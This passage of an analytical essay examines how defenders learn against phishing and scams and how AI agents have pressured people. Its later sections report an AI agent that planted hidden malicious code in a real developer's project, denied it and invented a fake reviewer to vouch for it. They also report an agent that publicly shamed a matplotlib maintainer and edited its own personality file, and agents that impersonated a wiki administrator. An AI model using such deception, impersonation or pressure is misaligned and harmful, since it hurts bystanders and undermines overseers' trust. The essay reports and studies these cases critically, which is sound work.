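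Spammers had been replacing letters with lookalike symbols and adding invisible characters so that a filter searching for a word wouldn't find it. Google responded with RETVec, a new way of converting text into numbers that copes with such changes (Amadeo, 2023, *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*). This is better than listing each misspelling because it deals with the whole family of disguises at once. Google claims a 38 percent improvement in spam detection, according to Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*.

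Spammers can get past even a very good filter by retrying. If it stops 99.9 percent of messages, a spammer who sends a million still gets a thousand through. But the recipients can report the message, and the filter can then catch the next million more easily.

### How long the gap lasts

Oest and colleagues measured how much harm phishing does before defenders react. They worked with a large financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake login pages load images from the real company's servers, so the company could see when its customers visited one. In the year starting October 2018, the team recorded about 4.8 million such visits by known customers and linked its data to 404,628 phishing addresses.

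In the average attack, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before any anti-phishing service detected the site, and the last arrived about 12 and a half hours after. By the time of detection, the site had already lured 62.73 percent of its victims. (The team counted as victims customers whose accounts later showed an intrusion or a fraudulent payment.)

Browser warnings worked well after detection. Attacks were 71.51 percent as effective one hour after detection as just before it, and 43.55 percent as effective after two hours. From the seventh hour on, they stayed below about 10 percent. Most of the harm therefore occurred before detection, as the formula for the update lag would suggest. Faster distribution could have helped only the roughly 37 percent of victims who came after detection.

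Attacks vary widely around the average. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13 percent of targeted customers. One campaign drew 49,627 visits in a single day, and daily updates would have been useless against it. Another lasted 259 days on a hacked website despite repeated reports.

That study covered one brand, and its method could detect only about 39 percent of the known phishing sites imitating that brand. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses aimed at 1,654 brands, checking each one every half hour. They measured each site's lifetime from when its address appeared in the database of APWG, the anti-phishing industry group, so their figures leave out the hours before anyone had noticed the site. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of being listed, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks.

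Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed only 18.4 percent of these addresses. The median delay in listing was 5.8 hours and the mean was 4.5 days, which meant many warnings came after the site had gone. Lee and colleagues used the downloadable version of the list. Chrome's enhanced mode also checks pages as people visit them, so some users had better protection than the downloadable list gives.

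Lee and colleagues also found that sites that changed their appearance more than a hundred times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. They take this as evidence that the changes help sites evade detection. Longer survival may also partly explain the number of changes, because a site that lasts 17 days has much more time to change.

There is better evidence that attackers benefit from moving to a different host, which doesn't require a better story or a new psychological trick. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Safe Browsing covered 74.2 percent of phishing pages on attackers' own domains, with a median delay of 51 minutes, but 18.4 percent of those made with free website builders, with a median delay of six hours.

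### Sharing what each defender sees

Phishers send the same attack to customers of many companies, so pooling reports should help somebody notice it sooner. APWG's database collects phishing addresses from banks, security companies and internet providers. Other schemes pass reports to whoever can take a site down. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals register, used the NetBeacon Reporter service to notify the company best placed to disable each domain.

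The information spreads slowly. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared APWG's database with public blocklists and found that APWG consistently detected phishing domains first. Phishing.Database, one of those blocklists, added them a median of 64.4 days later. Anyone relying on that list alone would have had little protection from attacks that last a day. Lee and colleagues think Safe Browsing's coverage may be low partly because Google isn't a member of APWG and doesn't see its data.

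In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of reporting 4,042 newly discovered scam sites to four protection services and to the companies hosting the sites. Over the following week, Safe Browsing's coverage of these sites rose from 16.3 to 33.0 percent, and that of Norton Safe Web, a browser extension, rose from 20.1 to 46.1 percent. The share of sites offline rose from 17.7 to 41.3 percent.

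Kaur and colleagues don't credit their reports with all of this, since the services also find sites on their own. The services confirmed that the reports had helped in 412 cases. More than half of the sites were still online after a week, even though an expert had reported each one in detail. An ordinary victim's report would probably achieve less.

### AI detectors for websites, calls and chats

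Kaur and colleagues found those sites with ReDence, a program that uses two small language models to investigate websites. It opens pages, fills in forms with invented details and searches the web to check a site's claims. One site offered a free backpack in the name of an American sports retailer. The program found that the names of the satisfied customers in the comments led nowhere and that the 15-minute countdown restarted whenever it ran out. After a short survey and a rigged game, the site asked for card details to deliver the prize.

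The team trained ReDence on seven kinds of scam and tested it on those and five others. It classified about 96 percent of all sites correctly, and 95 percent of those from the five kinds it wasn't trained on. An older detector that looks for a fixed set of features caught 81.9 percent of fake shops but only 17.9 percent of sweepstakes scams. These results support the claim that defenders learn, for new pretexts and scripts, because a program that checks whether a site's claims are true doesn't need earlier examples of the same story. ReDence also did better than two trained coders, who had up to two minutes per site and recognized only 37 of 60 scams.

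In a 28-day trial, ReDence examined 552,809 newly active websites and flagged 4,054, of which the team confirmed 4,042 as scams. The team also found one scam among 2,000 sites that ReDence had passed as harmless, which would imply roughly 270 misses overall. The trial's dates need correcting, which is a reason to treat the results as provisional. The preprint appeared in October 2026 but gives October 28 as the trial's end date and includes another week of monitoring after that.

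The scammers also had no chance to adapt to ReDence. Kaur and colleagues plan to publish the program, which will help other defenders but also let scammers practice against it in private.

The trial shows that existing tools have learned to catch sites that steal login details better than other sites. Of the sites that stole login details, 61.2 percent were already blocked by at least one of the four services when ReDence first found them, compared with only 17.4 percent of the other sites. The table shows results for Norton Safe Web, which had the highest overall coverage of the four.

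| Type of scam site | Blocked when found | Blocked within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or card company | 52.1% | 81.0% |
| Tech support | 38.5% | 65.8% |
| Investment | 17.3% | 44.1% |
| Online shopping | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| Employment | 12.3% | 35.7% |
| Home improvement | 10.8% | 33.7% |

The security industry has worked on fake login pages for two decades and has become good at detecting them. These pages are also easy to confirm as fraudulent, because they copy a real company's page at the wrong address. A fake investment firm is harder to confirm because it doesn't imitate a particular company, and its customers may believe for months that they are making money.

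Scam-call detectors have to decide during the call. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models on transcripts of scam and ordinary calls. Three caught every scam. But on artificial transcripts, most models had a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 0.70 to 0.77 when they judged the call as it happened, and 0.95 to 1.00 when they could read the whole transcript. The start of a scam call evidently looks much like the start of an honest one.

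The live figures would be worse in daily life, where scams are a smaller share of calls. A detector that catches every scam but also flags a third of honest calls has a precision of 0.75 when half of the calls are scams. If one call in a hundred is a scam, its precision falls to about 0.03.

Scammers can also alter their wording to mislead such models. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) cites work by Chang and colleagues that measured how often language models misclassify deliberately altered scam messages. Independent evidence on commercial scam detectors is scarce. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives has examined detectors from McAfee and Trend Micro, but its *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists both tests as commissioned by the vendor.

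### Features that are expensive to change

Defenders can learn quickly and still lose if they learn the wrong features of an attack. Security analysts often explain this with the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the traces an attack leaves by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker. David Bianco proposed the pyramid in a 2013 blog post and extended it a year later, according to the security company SOCRadar.

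The bottom level is hash values, which are fingerprints of exact files. Changing a single character in a file gives it a new hash, so an attacker can get around a blocked hash with almost no effort. The next levels up are internet addresses, domain names, traces left on a network or computer, and the attacker's tools. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker operates. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, calls these "sticky and expensive for an adversary to change". They are also the hardest for defenders to identify and build into security tools.

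The ranking is based on experience rather than measured costs, but it fits the evidence from phishing. Attackers replace web addresses within hours, while Google's defense against disguised letters forced spammers to abandon a whole technique.

The pyramid needs a second scale when applied to manipulation. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method for building detections that are both accurate and robust, meaning hard to evade. The table sorts scam features by both standards, which can conflict.

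| Feature of the scam | What it takes to change | How often honest messages share it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording or image | seconds, with a language model | rarely |
| Web address or phone number | a small fee or a free account | rarely |
| Pretext and channel | a new story and often a new script | sometimes |
| Psychological lever, such as urgency | a different way of getting people to comply | very often |
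| Payment to an account the thief controls | a different way of getting paid | never, for the payee they claim to be |

Urgency and authority rank high on the pyramid, which is the best argument for teaching people to recognize them, but they rank low on accuracy. AI has also made new pretexts much easier to produce, so a defense that relies on recognizing the story becomes less useful faster than when people had to write each one. Only the payment ranks high on both the pyramid and accuracy.

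### Controls on the action itself

The company that worked with Oest and colleagues used a control of this kind. When it detected a customer on a phishing page, it could secure the account without knowing what the email had said. The fraudulent payment came 5.19 days after the customer's visit on average, though the earliest came within an hour. The company protected tens of thousands of accounts this way. Although the victims had already fallen for the manipulation, many of them could have avoided losing any money.

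The same timing is a reason to delay payments. In the average attack, someone detected the phishing site about nine hours after the first victim arrived. If a bank held unusual payments for a day, it would usually know about the site before the first victim's money left. A delay helps much less against an investment scam, because the victim will probably still believe in the investment a day later.

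There is less direct evidence for calling back on a known number, and most of it comes from cases such as the Arup fraud, where contact with headquarters ended the deception. British losses have shifted away from redirected payments, which is mild evidence for a related control, checking the account holder's name.

A call-back only works if the attacker doesn't control the channel. In the purchase-order email from the Virus Bulletin test, the sender's address was apparently genuine, so a suspicious recipient who replied to check the order might have reached the attacker. The phone number in the signature would be no safer, so the number has to come from a record that existed before the request, and staff shouldn't accept changes to that record by email.

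Requiring a second approver has a similar weakness. If two people each catch 80 percent of fraudulent payments and judge independently, 4 percent get past both, but 20 percent get through if the second person approves whatever the first has approved. This control works better when the second person repeats the check with the supplier instead of rereading the same email. Attackers have responded by faking several colleagues at once, as in the Arup fraud, or by coaching a customer to give the bank false answers.

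These controls take time, and whether they're worthwhile depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose a call to a new supplier costs $10 in staff time, catches 80 percent of frauds, and saves $50,000 for each one it catches. The call pays for itself if more than one new supplier in 4,000 is an impostor. The same call before every $30 purchase would cost far more than it saved. So such rules usually apply only above a certain amount, and an attacker may respond by asking for several payments just below it.

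### People who learned from a machine

Professional Go players provide the best evidence that people can learn from strategies a machine discovered. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that no expert would have recommended. According to Scientific American, Shin and his colleagues later used an AI program to judge the quality of professionals' moves over seven decades. Quality stayed nearly level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

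Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones, so experimenting alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, treated the arrival of an unexpectedly strong Go program as a natural experiment and also compared the quality of professionals' moves.

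These findings count against the idea that people are helpless once a machine goes beyond what human experts know. If an AI found a new way to manipulate people, they might be able to learn to recognize it by studying it. But Go players learn under nearly ideal conditions: they can see every move, they know who won, and they can have a program evaluate any position. They are also full-time experts who want to learn, and they were copying the machine's good moves, which is easier than resisting an opponent that keeps changing tactics. The elite debaters who got eight hours of coaching against a persuasive AI had many of the same advantages but hardly improved.

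### Where learning has little to work with

All of these successes begin with someone noticing an attack. Phishing victims often find out within days, when money disappears, but people steered toward a worse decision by an AI adviser may never find out. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of the people who discussed an emotional problem with a manipulative agent noticed anything wrong. If one in ten of those who notice files a report, a defender who acts after ten reports will act after about a thousand people have been manipulated. Detectors that don't depend on victims' reports, like the phishing monitor of Oest and colleagues, avoid this problem, but they need a trace, such as an image request, that a conversation may not leave.

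When attackers tailor their messages, a report about one attack does less to protect other people. If a message refers to the recipient's sister, employer and recent operation, blocking that text protects nobody else. This hardly mattered in the data of Oest and colleagues, because a few very large attacks reached most of the victims. Cheap AI could change that by making a million different messages as easy to send as a million copies. Even then, the messages may share a web address, a phone number or a bank account. Ma and colleagues grouped scam reports by such details and found that one campaign covered all 18 scripts, so blocking its numbers and addresses could have disrupted all of them at once. A scammer who uses only new accounts and conversation leaves defenders far fewer details for linking reports.

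Influence on beliefs is harder still, because defenders can't easily confirm that an attack took place. Anyone can verify that a login page isn't the bank's, but deciding whether a conversation about immigration was manipulative takes judgment. Even two researchers who knew the taxonomy agreed only moderately when they labeled the replies in the DISARM experiment. A filter retrained on such labels will learn the labelers' opinions along with whatever manipulation they found. People could also report arguments because they dislike them, as they already do on social media.

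Defenders also have no payment to delay or supplier to call. They can still detect a campaign that uses thousands of fake accounts by examining the accounts, whatever the content of its messages. But if the company that runs a chatbot is manipulating its users, it also holds the records of the conversations, and outsiders can learn from the attack only if someone makes the company share them.

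## Incidents in which AI agents chose how to pressure people

Outsiders have been able to study a few incidents in which an AI agent pressured people during a task that didn't call for it. The two clearest took place in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. An attacker may therefore need to win over only one tired person to get malicious code into a widely used program, as someone nearly did in 2024.

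### The xz campaign and the warning signs

xz is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz more or less alone. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that changes were taking too long and that xz needed another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a hidden back door that could have given its owner control of a great many computers.

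Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door at the end of March because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than expected. By then the back door had reached only a few editions of Linux, most of them meant for testing. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Most people who have studied the case assume the complaining accounts were part of the same operation.

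In April 2024, two foundations that support open-source projects, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, published a list of warning signs for maintainers. The signs included little-known people who pursue a maintainer persistently, even if they are friendly, newcomers who ask for a maintainer's powers, endorsements from other unknown accounts, code or files that are hard to read, and urgency that cuts a review short. OpenJS had recently received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked to become maintainers of one of its projects to fix unspecified security problems. OpenJS gave none of them access.

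The refusal gives the learning claim a little support, but the learning was slow. The complaints about Collin appeared in 2022, and the warning about such complaints came two years later, after an engineer had noticed a slow login.

### A fake reviewer for malicious code

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that used several of the same methods on a real maintainer. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and its task was to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had internet access so it could download tools. It had no instructions about whether to deceive people.

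In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also broke rules in some runs where they had what they needed.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent targeted a real developer by mistake. His email address used an internet domain that also appeared in the agent's test system's records, and the agent wrongly inferred that infecting his software would get it into the simulated network. One of his projects was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Under the name miraholt31, the agent submitted a change that it described as a crash fix but that contained hidden malicious code. It also emailed two developers under invented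 identities.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, altered the code, and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany named Lena Brandt, then said she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

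Willison (2026), a programming and AI blogger, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two wouldn't look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

Demir told Reuters, in a story NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and decided he had been right. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change.

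Demir could resolve his doubts because the agent controlled neither of these checks, whereas the fraudsters in the Arup case had arranged the video call themselves.

The press accounts show that Demir raised the alarm first, although AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have noticed it without Demir. AISI concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

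The sequence of events is well documented. AISI has the agent's transcripts, GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke the site's rules, and Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails. It is less clear whether the agent thought its targets were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still took the developers to be part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence mixed. A model might act differently toward people it had clearly identified as bystanders, so the incident is better evidence of which tactics a model picks than of how readily it would use them on the public.

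The incident also doesn't establish a reliable rate. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in its 43 runs, and most belonged to the one sequence described above. If only one of those 43 runs led to sustained pressure on people, the true rate under these conditions could be from below 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. AISI also tested the models in configurations that the public can't buy.

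The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Each new agent could therefore build on an earlier one's work, which the simple retry calculation leaves out.

The table compares the incident with the 2024 warning signs.

| Warning sign | xz, 2021 to 2024 | AISI's agent, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
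| Persistent approaches by a little-known person | more than two years of useful work | a day and a half, from new accounts |
| Newcomer seeks a maintainer's powers | yes, with other accounts calling for a new maintainer | no open request, but an attempt to steal the login details |
| Endorsement by other unknown accounts | yes | yes |
| Hidden or unreadable code | yes | yes |
| Urgency that shortens the review | yes, complaints about delay | repeated demands to accept the change |

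A maintainer who knew the list would have had reason to distrust both accounts, but none of the reports of the incident mentions it. The fake endorsement was one of the signs on the list, and the foundations had described the tactic two years earlier. It still made Demir, a careful person, less sure of himself.

The agent may not have been copying xz, despite the resemblance. Fake endorsements are much older than xz, and language models learn from text that is full of them. Huang and colleagues' model also produced textbook tactics by default.

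The attacks differed most in how long they took. Jia Tan earned Collin's trust over years, whereas everything on AISI's timeline happened within 34.5 hours. That haste probably made the agent easier to catch, since neither of its accounts had a history to offset the suspicious code. A patient agent would be harder to spot, and it could cultivate many maintainers at once for much less than human operators would cost. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who specializes in such attacks, told Reuters that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of these attempts.

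### A public attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new code and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn to contribute.

The agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and linked to it in the project's discussion. Willison quotes the accompanying comment, which ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Another post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed the agent's next steps, which were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to other matplotlib maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

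The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator claims to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. A file defining the agent's personality contained instructions not to "stand down" if it was right, to push back when necessary, and not to be "an asshole".

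The agent used guilt, attacked Shambaugh's reputation, and appealed to the principle that open-source projects should judge the code and not the contributor. That appeal resembles Cialdini's principle of consistency because it holds a community to a commitment it is supposed to have made, but a sincere person could make the same argument. Shambaugh's answer was that the task existed to teach people. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was also too fragile to be worth including.

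Most of the 2024 warning signs don't fit this case. The agent's accounts identified it as an AI, no fake supporters appeared, and nobody has reported anything malicious in the code. The agent also said openly what it wanted, while the foundations had warned about people who hide their aims.

The rule about human involvement, a tactic-independent control, kept the agent's code out, but it protected only the software, and nobody stopped the post before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates, from impression rather than a count, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that the post worked better on bystanders than on its target.

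The agent later published an apology. The operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and the GitHub account became inactive.

### Doubts about who directed the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are the victim's own judgments, though he details the evidence on each side.

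Activity records provide the firmest evidence. Shambaugh analyzed the agent's GitHub activity and found that it worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. No person keeps that up, so a human impostor is unlikely. But an operator needs only a few seconds to send an instruction, and the records don't include private messages, so they do little to show whether the agent acted alone or followed an order.

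The operator's statement doesn't settle how much the operator directed the agent, because it is anonymous and its writer has a motive to play down their own part. One passage reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably a slip for "did not". 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent". It points out that people had passed off a lot of human activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as impressive AI behavior.

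Even if nobody ordered the attack, people contributed to it. The operator gave the agent a blog and told it to respond without asking. The agent could also edit its own personality file, and the operator claims not to know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared there. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added or changed others.

Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy makes little difference to potential victims, since personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. It matters more for the novelty claim, because if the operator suggested a public shaming, the incident provides no evidence about which approaches AI systems come up with by themselves.

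### Impersonation on a wiki

A case that became public around the start of September 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, quotes a report that the agents made some of their edits under an administrator's name. One of their accounts had the administrator's username with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

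Using an administrator's name is a form of false authority, and spammers have long used lookalike letters. But the account Moody quotes gives the reason for the impersonation as unknown and describes no attempt to get a person to do anything. The agents may have been trying to keep their edits from being removed, or to influence one another. The case is evidence that agents will impersonate people, but only weak evidence that they will pressure them.

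### How new the approaches were

The wording in all these incidents was new, as it is in most messages. AISI's agent used ordinary pretexts, a bug fix and a code review, on channels that programmers use every day. The matplotlib agent's pretext was newer, because accusing a maintainer of prejudice against AI contributors makes sense only once AI systems submit code. Neither agent used a new psychological mechanism. AISI's agent used social validation, in the form of a second reviewer who agreed with the first, and the matplotlib agent used fear of public shame.

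Comments on the AISI incident can make it sound newer than it was. AISI describes the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new", and the security expert Maxie Reynolds told Reuters that it was "the future of social-engineering attacks", but Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets. These views are compatible if the behavior is new because the agents chose the tactics themselves. People have long invented colleagues to vouch for them, but an agent that does this without anyone suggesting it is a new kind of attacker.

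The AISI incident more closely matches the retry claim. When Demir exposed the first version of the code, the agent tried a denial, a revised version and a second identity, and it considered adopting a third. It failed, but it had only a few people to target, and one of them had already published a warning the others could read. An agent that approached each maintainer privately wouldn't have had that problem.

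### Manipulation that leaves no report

None of these incidents came to light because someone recognized manipulation by an AI. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The matplotlib agent published its attack under an account that people already knew belonged to an AI. Demir realized that someone was lying to him, but he thought it was a human hacker until AISI contacted him. Without AISI's records, that incident would probably have been recorded as an ordinary hacking attempt by a person.

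Successful manipulation is even less likely to appear in the record. The xz back door, for example, nearly went undetected. Suppose agents make 100 attempts to manipulate people and 20 succeed. If people report nine out of ten failures but only one in ten successes, the record will contain 72 failures and 2 successes, and the success rate will appear to be less than 3 percent instead of 20 percent.

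The same selection affects which tactics appear in the record. People are more likely to notice and report an approach that resembles something they have heard of, such as a fake endorsement, than one that no list describes, which they would more often mistake for honest conversation. The familiar tactics in these few cases are therefore weak evidence that AI systems use only familiar tactics. They are equally weak evidence that AI systems also use unfamiliar ones, since those would be missing from the record if no system used them.

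Reading agents' transcripts can reduce the problem, because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert analysis, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time. Fake accounts and malicious code are fairly easy to find in a transcript, but a persuasive message with no false statements is much harder to classify, as the DISARM team's attempt at labeling suggests.
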